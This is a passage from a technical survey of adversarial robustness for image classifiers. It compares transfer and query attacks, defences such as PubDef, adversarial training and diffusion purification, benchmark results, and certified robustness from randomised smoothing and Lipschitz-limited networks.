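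Fenaux and colleagues conclude that many published tests have made defended models look safer than they are by using only undefended surrogates. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to PubDef, because half the source models in its tests were robustly trained. It applies at least partly to *LOTOS* and GAL, because nobody attacked those ensembles with surrogates trained by the same method. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studied transfer between defences, similarly recommends that testers check whether an attack that breaks one defence also breaks related defences.

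The results seem to favour hiding whether a model has a defence at all. Fenaux and colleagues calculated the benefit as a game. These are the victim's total error rates on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks:

| Surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender conceals this and the attacker wrongly guesses that the model is undefended, the error rate is 30.01%, or 6.4 points lower. But a sensible attacker won't keep guessing wrongly. At equilibrium, the defender deploys an undefended model about 22% of the time to keep the attacker uncertain, and the error rate is 36.07%, about a third of a point lower than when the defender announces the defense.

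The saving was similarly small elsewhere, at zero for 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset and at most 1.04 points for the rest. When the attacker could also choose the algorithm, concealment saved 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. Few operators would leave a model undefended a fifth of the time for so small a gain. The benefit of matching is the stronger finding, and it is a reason to test against matched surrogates rather than rely on attackers' ignorance. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a defender who mixed several different defences might gain more from concealment, but they didn't test this.

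### Query attacks on models built to resist transfer

PubDef also depends on the operator stopping query-based attacks. Without such protection, an attacker with 1,000 queries and access to confidence scores reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. On CIFAR-100 the figure was 0.3%, below even the 1.8% of an undefended network. Sitawarin and colleagues then added an existing protection that mixes random noise into each input to confuse the attacker's measurements:

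| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy, no noise | 1,000 queries, no noise | Clean accuracy, with noise | 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

With this amount of noise, PubDef slightly outscored adversarial training against query-based attacks, but its lead in clean accuracy fell from nearly 11 points to about 4. An operator who can limit queries by other means can leave out the noise and keep the larger lead.

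Zimmer and Karame's experiments with the learning rate show a similar conflict. The clearest case is an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on its own share of the data:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2% | 44% |

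This ensemble produced both of the main results in Zimmer and Karame. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 points, and raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28 points. The 64-point gain came from lowering the rate from 0.4, which is four times the usual rate. Lowering it from the usual 0.1 gained 59 points but reduced clean accuracy by 9 points. Less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and larger batches also helped against transfer attacks.

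They argue that the roughness that hinders transfer also lets smaller perturbations fool the network, and a query-based attacker can search for those directly. Whatever the cause, a defender can't assume that a model that resists transferred attacks will also resist query-based ones. The objection about secrecy also applies to the 64-point gain, because an attacker who guessed the learning rate could train surrogates more like the defended model.

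### Other objectives not tied to one network

The theory of gradient alignment suggests that a defender could train a network whose gradients point away from those of public models, instead of training on those models' attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this by adapting TRS, holding the public models fixed and applying its penalties to one new network. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 49.9% robust accuracy under the transfer test and 86.1% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was higher than the 30.1% of an ordinary TRS ensemble but far below the 88.6% from training on the attacks themselves. The researchers describe gradient penalties as an indirect way to reach the same goal and suggest combining them with training on attacks.

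Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, apply the idea of many sources to a separate cleaning network. The classifier stays fixed. A second network, *E*, looks at the input and estimates the perturbation, and the system subtracts that estimate before classification. Training adjusts *E* to lower

$$L\big(C(x+\rho-E(x+\rho)),\,y\big)$$

where *C* is the classifier and ρ is the attacker's perturbation. *E* therefore doesn't have to recover the perturbation exactly. It has only to leave an image that the classifier labels correctly.

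A cleaner trained on attacks from one model works much less well when the attacker uses a different one. Liu and colleagues therefore switch the source model after each batch, favoring one unlike the model just used. They measure the difference between two models by comparing the distributions of their output scores on the same data, and add a second factor to control how often each model is used. Unlike PubDef, which groups its source models by training method, this procedure doesn't need the models to be labeled that way.

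With a ResNet-34 classifier as the victim, they report average defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. These figures aren't comparable with PubDef's, which give accuracy under the worst attack rather than an average. The winner of the 2017 competition, also a denoiser, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% on some attacks. A harder test would be to have the attacker train a similar cleaner and attack it together with a surrogate classifier.

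### Newer attacks and newer public models

PubDef's test used attack algorithms published up to 2022 and models that were public in 2023. It included a basic attack that used several source models at once. That attack left accuracy at 91.7%, while the best attack using a single source lowered it to 88.6%. Sitawarin and colleagues left the more sophisticated ensemble attacks of 2023 to later work. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) has since proposed a way for such attacks to use many surrogate models without a proportional increase in computation.

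The original results don't establish how PubDef would fare against these, but they give some idea of the risk. Newer algorithms aren't always stronger. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, VNI-FGSM (2021) did more damage to defended CIFAR-10 models than OPS (2025) when the attacker used a defended surrogate. But PubDef lost nearly 8 points on ImageNet to algorithms it wasn't trained on, so a further loss there wouldn't be surprising.

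A new type of public model is the greater threat. When Sitawarin and colleagues left attacks from the corruption-trained group out of training, those attacks cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 56.9%. Developers might publish a new type of model at any time, and the defender would then have to prepare attacks on it and retrain. PubDef networks are themselves a new type, so if operators adopted the method and a few released their weights, every attacker would have the matched surrogate that the original test left out.

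## Shared benchmarks: adversarial training and purification under transfer attack

An operator who uses PubDef has to prepare new attacks and retrain whenever developers publish a new type of model. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it generates its attacks from the network being trained, and purification doesn't need a list of surrogate models either. Public benchmarks now cover both defences, so many of the attacks on them come from people with no stake in the result.

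### Training against the worst change

In 2018 Madry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is a white-box attack. For each training image *x*, it looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average of these worst losses.

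Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with several steps of PGD, then updates the weights while holding the altered images fixed. This is sound if PGD has found the worst change to an image, because a small weight update then changes the worst-case loss by the same amount as it changes the loss on that altered image. If the search is too weak, the network can lower its training loss without becoming robust, as happened with single-step training on ImageNet.

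The earlier example illustrates the formula. It has two measurements, one noisy but hard to reverse and the other precise but easy to reverse. The best ordinary classifier gives the precise measurement 40 times the weight of the noisy one. It's right almost 99% of the time on unaltered inputs, but only about 8% of the time when an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2.

After the attack, the second measurement points on average to the wrong label, so any weight on it does harm, and adversarial training sets that weight to zero. Clean accuracy falls to 84%, but accuracy under attack rises to 79%. An attacker can't push accuracy below 79% with any surrogate, because no permitted change moves the first measurement by more than 0.2.

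The protection depends on how far an attacker can shift each measurement. A shift of up to 0.8, four times the training budget, cuts the same classifier's accuracy to 58%, not much better than guessing.

### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores defended models under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that Li and colleagues also used. Its entry rules exclude models that behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Such defences, unless proven robust, often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. Outsiders can submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

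AutoAttack uses the model's weights, so accuracy under AutoAttack is also a rough lower limit on accuracy under transfer attacks with the same perturbation budget. The limit is rough because AutoAttack may fail on some images where a transfer attack would succeed.

In a copy of the CIFAR-10 table that Carlini posted online, the two leading entries date from 2023. One is a 70-layer network with 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. The other changes the architecture and scores 93.27% and 71.07%. Both were trained with an extra 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. With the same amount of extra data, the new architecture therefore added only 0.38 points of robust accuracy.

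*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the record to 73.71%. The researchers fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict how robust accuracy changes with the resources used in training. They found that robust accuracy improved with a better balance between model size and dataset size, a better generator of synthetic images, and more computation. Li and colleagues' ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks scored 51.75% under AutoAttack at almost the same perturbation budget. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the 22-point gap to any one cause, but the best scores have come from large networks and very large training sets.

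The scaling laws also predict a ceiling below 100%, however much computation a developer adds. To find out why, the researchers showed people the altered images that their best network got wrong, and people misread many of them too. A change within the ℓ∞ budget can apparently make a 32-by-32-pixel photograph stop looking like its label. The researchers call such images invalid and argue for attacks that take validity into account. A model that agreed perfectly with human judgement would still lose points on the current test, so the top of the scale doesn't measure robustness.

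As with the ADP ensemble, re-testing removed the apparent gain from an add-on called MeanSparse. On the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, MeanSparse seemed to raise an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack that replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation when computing gradients cut this to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's score. A separate attack on the original network lowered its score by only 0.01 points.

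Scale has also reduced the loss of clean accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench reach about 93% on clean images, 8 points more than the adversarially trained network in PubDef's comparison. They are large networks that need a lot of computation for every answer. An operator who chooses one of them over PubDef now gives up about 3 points of clean accuracy instead of 11, and gets a defence that also resists white-box attacks. The loss on ImageNet was larger, at 17 points in PubDef's comparison.

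### A benchmark of transfer attacks

AutoAttack measures what an attacker can do with the model's weights. To test defences against attackers who lack the weights, Wang and colleagues ran their collection of more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They prepared most of the attacks on a single undefended ResNet-50, then tested them on four convolutional networks (including the ResNet-50 itself), four vision transformers and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing and three methods that clean the image first: HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition; NRP, another trained denoiser; and DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model.

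The benchmark's usual starting point is MI-FGSM, the iterative attack with momentum. At each step *t* it updates a running direction *g* and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f'(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f'(x_t),y)\|_1} \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

*f′* is the surrogate, μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep, and clipping keeps the image within the perturbation budget. Directions that recur across steps build up, and those that suit only one peculiarity of the surrogate tend to cancel out.

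OPS, which had the highest average success rate in the benchmark, computes the gradient over many copies of the image, each with its own transformations and random noise. A perturbation that works on all the copies depends less on the details of the surrogate. OPS needs far more computation than MI-FGSM, which computes ten gradients per image. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports that OPS took 6.3 seconds per image on a graphics card when it used 200 copies at each of ten steps, or about 2,000 gradient computations.

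A third attack, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate until its gradients point in directions that make real images more or less typical of their class. The resulting perturbations should look more like real differences between classes, which are harder for a defence to ignore.

The table gives the share of images that each victim got wrong. I-FGSM is the plain ten-step attack without momentum.

| Victim | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | OPS | DRA |
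|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT), undefended | 7.5% | 14.5% | 90.6% | 75.3% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 88.9% | 75.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 60.9% | 70.8% |

Switching the attack from MI-FGSM to OPS raises the undefended transformer's error by 76 points and DiffPure's by almost exactly as much, compared with 42 points for randomised smoothing and 20 for the adversarially trained model. DiffPure stops nearly all the MI-FGSM examples, so testing with MI-FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness.

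### What the adversarially trained model's score means

The figures in the MI-FGSM column include mistakes the adversarially trained model would make without any attack, so reading them as attack success makes adversarial training look worse than no defence at all. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's error on clean images, but their other results give a good idea of it. The lowest error in any of their untargeted tests is 38.4%, and dozens of very different attacks produce errors between 39% and 45%. If those attacks hardly affect the model, its clean error must be close to 38%. The ImageNet network in PubDef's comparison had a similar clean error of 37% (63.0% accuracy).

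On that estimate, the model classifies about 62% of the unaltered images correctly. If the images it already got wrong stay wrong under attack, MI-FGSM fools it on about 4% of the rest, OPS on 37% and DRA on 53%. The same correction hardly changes the transformer's figures, because its clean error can't be much above 7.5%. OPS fools the transformer on about 90% of the images it classifies correctly without an attack.

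The budget also puts the adversarially trained model at a disadvantage. The benchmark allows changes of 16/255. Wang and colleagues don't state the training budget, but Fenaux and colleagues tested RobustBench's ImageNet models at 4/255, a common choice for that dataset. If this model was trained for 4/255, it was tested on perturbations four times larger than any used in its training, and the two-measurement example shows how badly a model can perform under those conditions. Its 29% accuracy under DRA is therefore weak evidence about its performance within the budget it was trained for.

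The choice of surrogates, however, favors the adversarially trained model. Nearly all the attacks are generated on undefended networks, and Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks generated on defended surrogates are much more effective against defended models. Attacking several undefended networks at once doesn't make up for this. The standard attack on four convolutional networks raises the adversarially trained model's error only to 43.4%, and the best attack in that category raises it to 48.6%. DRA does better with one surrogate, perhaps because its fine-tuning gives the surrogate some of the properties of a robust network. The benchmark doesn't include the obvious next test, which is to run OPS on an adversarially trained surrogate.

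An operator may care more about overall accuracy than about how many attacks succeed. If we use the I-FGSM column as a proxy for clean error and a share *q* of all inputs are OPS attacks, the undefended transformer is right on (92.5 − 83.1*q*)% of inputs and the adversarially trained model on (60.3 − 21.2*q*)%. The adversarially trained model is right more often only when *q* exceeds 52%, and few services face attacks on half their inputs. Adversarial training may still be the better choice if a wrong answer under attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, or if the operator has the resources for one of the newer models with higher clean accuracy.

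### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem of clean error because, with a thousand possible classes, a model that misclassifies an unaltered image will seldom predict the attacker's label.

Of the 25 attacks that Wang and colleagues tested in this way, 24 succeeded against the adversarially trained model at most 0.3% of the time. The strongest overall was L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack. It made the undefended transformer give the chosen label on 41.5% of images and succeeded against HGD on 86.8%. It succeeded on 2.9% with DiffPure, 0.2% with adversarial training and 0.0% with randomised smoothing. Even at 16/255, these three defences prevent an attacker from choosing which wrong answer the model gives in nearly every case.

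The exception is OPS, with a reported success rate of 45.2% against the adversarially trained model. This is hard to believe as a targeted result, because OPS reached the chosen label on only 13.0% of images for the undefended transformer and 19.7% for VGG-16. Most likely, the defence figures in that row include any wrong answer. If so, 45.2% would be about 5 points above the adversarially trained model's usual error under weak attacks, and the 36.3% for randomised smoothing would be about 10 points above its usual error. Wang and colleagues don't explain the row. They write that all the targeted attacks had limited effect on the defences, which in the other rows is true for adversarial training, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, but not for HGD. Until someone repeats the test, the figure shouldn't count as evidence that targeted attacks defeat adversarial training.

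They also write that the Everywhere attack, which was designed for targeted use, performs best on nearly all victims. But in their results L2T, which they included only for reference, equals or beats it on every victim and averages 56.6% to Everywhere's 41.3%.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, introduced in 2022, first adds random noise to the input and then has a diffusion model remove it. If *x′* is the input, *z* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the input to keep, the noisy image is

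$$x_{noisy} = \sqrt{a}\;x' + \sqrt{1-a}\;z$$

Diffusion purification adds noise to the image to mask the adversarial perturbation. The diffusion model then reconstructs a plausible photograph from the noisy image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the details that distinguish one class from another.

An adversarial perturbation can survive the added noise if it shifts many neighbouring pixels in the same direction. In an example with invented numbers, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a perturbation of 16/255 has a size of about 0.125. If *a* is 0.81, the perturbation shrinks to 0.113 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.436, nearly four times as large, so the noise hides the change to any single pixel. But if the perturbation shifts a block of 100 neighbouring pixels in the same direction, the standard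 deviation of the average noise over the block is only 0.044, while the average shift is still 0.113. The diffusion model may then treat the shift as part of the picture.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. TIM, an attack that blurs its gradients and so produces smoother perturbations, succeeds less often than the random-resizing attack DIM against the undefended transformer (15.3% versus 27.5%) but more often against DiffPure (32.3% versus 19.9%). PI-FGSM, which spreads excess perturbation to surrounding pixels, also succeeds much more often against DiffPure (38.3%) than against the transformer (16.3%). OPS adds random noise to the copies of the input it attacks, so its perturbations are already built to work under noise like that added in DiffPure's first step. That may be why it succeeds so often against both DiffPure and randomised smoothing.

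White-box tests of purification are difficult because the attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step, and the random noise changes that gradient each time. RobustBench's ban on randomness would exclude DiffPure for this reason. A transfer attack needs no gradient from the purifier, so it is a useful check on white-box results. If an image made on an ordinary ResNet-50 still fools the classifier after purification, any white-box test at the same budget that found high robust accuracy was too weak. The 88.9% error under OPS is strong evidence of this kind at 16/255, but it doesn't show how DiffPure performs at smaller budgets.

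Wang and colleagues don't name the classifier behind DiffPure, so the undefended transformer isn't an exact control. Liang and colleagues supply one by testing the same two transformers with and without cleaning. Their attack, PIA, averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, each warped as if the camera had moved. PIA-Mix replaces about half the warps with copies resized and blended at several scales. These are the error rates under PIA-Mix, prepared on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255:

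| Classifier | No cleaning | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 64.5% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 32.9% |
| ConViT | 58.5% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 29.9% |

DiffPure halves the error and does better than either trained denoiser. These figures don't show its worst case, because Liang and colleagues used OPS only on undefended models. OPS takes about six seconds per image and PIA-Mix about one, but the extra time matters little to an attacker who has one valuable image to get through.

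### Recent attacks on older defences

Liang and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet model. Ten combinations of attack and surrogate produced error rates between 40.5% and 43.5%, close to those from weak attacks in the earlier benchmark. The newest transformations therefore offer little improvement against adversarial training when the surrogate is undefended.

The attacks succeeded more often against networks trained on attacks from fixed outside models, the method of Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues. Under PIA-Mix, the two Inception v3 versions had error rates of 65.3% and 59.8%, and the Inception ResNet version had 39.4%. In the 2017 tests, at the same budget, comparable Inception v3 networks had an error rate of about 34% under the worst transfer attack, a figure that includes their mistakes on clean images. The networks were trained on single-step attacks, and many-step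 attacks now transfer much better.

On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues attacked two ensembles whose labels suggest that they are GAL and DVERGE. They prepared PIA-Mix on two undefended surrogates together, and it caused errors of 83.6% and 81.1%. The budget was again 16/255, twice the usual for CIFAR-10, and they included no ordinary ensemble for comparison. The result still agrees with Kariyappa and Qureshi's own finding that GAL helps less at larger budgets.

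### How the choice of victim changes the ranking

The strongest attacks vary with the victim model, which matters to a defender who wants to run only those. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types: convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses, and dynamic networks, which process a small version of the image first and finer detail only if their confidence is low. The study used 5,000 images that all seven of its surrogate models classified correctly. It measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim.

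The table shows part of their results for attacks made on a ResNet-50. Each row has a different winner.

| Victim | Plain PGD | TI | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.9% | 31.2% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 3.8% | 6.3% | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| Dynamic ResNet-50, small patches | 7.7% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |

TI is the gradient-blurring attack that Wang and colleagues call TIM. It was the weakest attack on VGG-16, behind even plain PGD, but the strongest on the dynamic network. SGM and LinBP, which both change how gradients flow back through the surrogate, rank in opposite order on VGG-16 and the transformer. The ranking of attacks also changed when Yu and colleagues changed the perturbation budget.

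The same thing happens with attacks that use several surrogates. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, compared recent methods on undefended networks. CWA, which looks for weaknesses the surrogates share, averaged 30.5% on transformers, while SVRE, which reduces the variation between their gradients, averaged 18.9%. On convolutional networks, SVRE led 32.4% to 21.3%. Both did worse than a plain average of the surrogates' predictions on one of the two network types.

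Yu and colleagues propose scoring attacks on many victim models together. One of their protocols treats the averaged outputs of all the victims as a single model, another counts how many victims each image fools, and the strictest counts an image only if it fools every victim. No image in their study fooled all 18 victims, and they conclude that earlier work overestimated transfer. This is a fair criticism of claims that an attack works on any model, but it's less reassuring to an operator who runs only one model, because an image that fails on the other 17 can still fool that one.

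Averages can also mislead a defender. Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over all 13 victim models, which for most attacks include the surrogate. MI-FGSM averages 38.3% with the surrogate, a ResNet-50, and 33.1% without it. OPS has the highest average, at 91.2% against 86.4% for DRA. But DRA's success rate is 10 points higher than OPS's against the adversarially trained model and 16 points higher against randomised smoothing, so testing either defence with OPS alone would miss the more dangerous attack.

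Results also vary between laboratories. Running OPS from a ResNet-50 against a ViT with a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues obtained 90.6% and Liang and colleagues obtained 79.5%. They used different step sizes, and possibly different versions of the networks. This 11-point difference is larger than most of the improvements reported in new attack papers and many of the gains claimed for defences.

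## Proofs: certified robustness and what its guarantee covers

A certificate is a proof that covers every change to the input within a stated radius, so unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't depend on which attacks the testers ran. Within that radius, the guarantee holds even if an attacker trains a surrogate with the defender's own method or invents a new attack.

The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy against transfer, query-based and white-box attacks, as long as the attacker stays within that radius. For large photographs, though, the provable radii are much smaller than the perturbations allowed in transfer benchmarks.

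### From a majority vote to a radius

Randomised smoothing takes the majority vote of a classifier *f* over many noisy copies of the input. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where η is random noise added to every pixel value and σ is its standard deviation. If an attacker moves the image by a distance that is short compared with σ, the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change.

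Suppose *f* answers "cat" on a share *p* of the noisy copies of an image, and the attacker moves the image by δ. The proof looks for the classifier that agrees with this share *p* but loses the most "cat" votes after the move. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with "cat" on the side the attacker is leaving. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the share of "cat" votes is still at least

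$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Cat" keeps its majority while this is above one half, which means while the expression in brackets is positive. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes, while a change of length 0.64 could leave it with only about half.

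This version assumes that a single rival label gets all the other votes. If the runner-up's share is at most *q*, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))/2. In the example, a runner-up with 2% of the votes would raise the radius to 0.83. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same shares and fails just beyond *R*.

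More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also hides the details that distinguish classes. Cohen and colleagues trained *f* on noisy images to limit the resulting loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and the system certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

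Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then counts that label's votes among 100,000 new copies. It replaces the observed share with a lower confidence bound, chosen so that the true share is below the bound in at most 0.1% of runs. If the bound exceeds one half, the system returns the label and a radius; otherwise it abstains.

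With σ = 0.5, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 89.7% and a radius of 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound falls to about 77.5% and the radius to 0.38. Even a unanimous vote proves only a limited radius, about 1.2 with 1,000 copies and 1.9 with 100,000, and increasing the radius further takes many more copies.

Certification requires heavy computation, taking 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph and 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card of the time. A system can use far fewer copies to classify an image without certifying it. With 100 copies, classifying an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

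An attacker can also cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example, a change of length 0.63 could reduce the share of "cat" votes to 50.9%. That is still a majority, but 100 copies are too few to distinguish it reliably from a tie. The certificate guarantees that the winner of the true vote won't change, but not that the system will give an answer.

A deployed system sees only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered, but it can still calculate a certified radius around that image. If the attacker's change was smaller than this radius, the original image lies within it, so the model would have given it the same label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A model can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a large certified radius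 around it, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

### How small the guarantee is

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a perturbation changes all of them equally, its ℓ2 length is the change per value multiplied by about 388 (√150,528). A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers an equal change of up to about 0.33/255 per value, or about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The transfer benchmarks allow 16/255 per value, which can add up to an ℓ2 length of about 24, nearly 49 times the certified radius.

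The same radius allows much larger changes when the attacker concentrates them on a few values. For example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could change a single value by 127 steps. But gradient-based transfer attacks usually spread their changes over the whole image, and the guarantee is weak against these attacks.

The gap is narrower for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3/255 to every value, while the common budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which allows a larger σ and a larger radius. Making an image four times as wide and four times as high lets σ grow about fourfold, but it also quadruples the ℓ2 length of the same change to every value, so the guarantee per pixel stays roughly the same.

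*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes converting ℓ2 guarantees from smoothing as the state of the art for the ℓ∞ norm, though researchers could also certify that norm directly. Researchers therefore still normally compare a smoothing certificate with an ℓ∞ budget by dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input values.

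### Deterministic certificates

Smoothing certificates carry a small chance of error because they rest on random samples. Other methods avoid this chance of error by analyzing the network itself. The most direct is exact verification, which uses a solver to search for any permitted change to the input that alters the answer. For the common networks built from ReLU units, this is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

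Interval bounds take less computation. The method starts with the range of values each pixel could take after an attack and uses it to calculate the range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be, because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. Suppose two units both compute *x* + 1, where *x* can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always 0, but the interval method uses only the range of each unit, 0.9 to 1.1, so it computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a deep network that is quite robust. Training can keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts what the network can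 learn.

Lipschitz-limited networks control how fast the scores can change. If moving the input by a distance *r* moves the list of class scores by at most *Lr*, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2*Lr*. With *F_y* as the highest score, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$R = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For a network with Lipschitz constant *L* = 1 whose two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the certified radius is 0.99. Computing it takes one run of the network, compared with 100,000 for a smoothing certificate.

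A useful value of *L* is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper limit, but usually a very loose one. If each of twenty layers stretches its input by at most a factor of 2, the product is about a million, which would reduce the radius in the example to about one millionth. Designers therefore build the network from layers with a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching or shrinking it, so the product is also an accurate limit.

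Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most such networks had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices and correct the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions with operations that shift some of the features by one position. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

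These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one to two billion parameters. They report improving certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1 over earlier Lipschitz-limited networks, and the gains did not level off as the networks grew. Current vision transformers can't use the method unchanged because standard attention layers have no simple Lipschitz limit.

### Smoothing with a diffusion model

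Smoothing an existing classifier is difficult because it was not trained on heavily noisy inputs. Denoised smoothing addresses this by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a published diffusion model as the denoiser and a published classifier, without retraining either.

For each noisy copy, the system finds the stage of the diffusion process that has the same amount of noise. If *a* is again the number that sets how much of the image that stage keeps, this means solving

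$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

With σ = 0.5, *a* is 0.8. The system scales the noisy image to match, uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, and passes this estimate to the classifier. It then counts the votes and calculates the radius as before. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together serve as *f*, and the theorem applies to any *f*.

DiffPure uses similar components but has no proof. Denoised smoothing also counts the predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and that count supports the guarantee.

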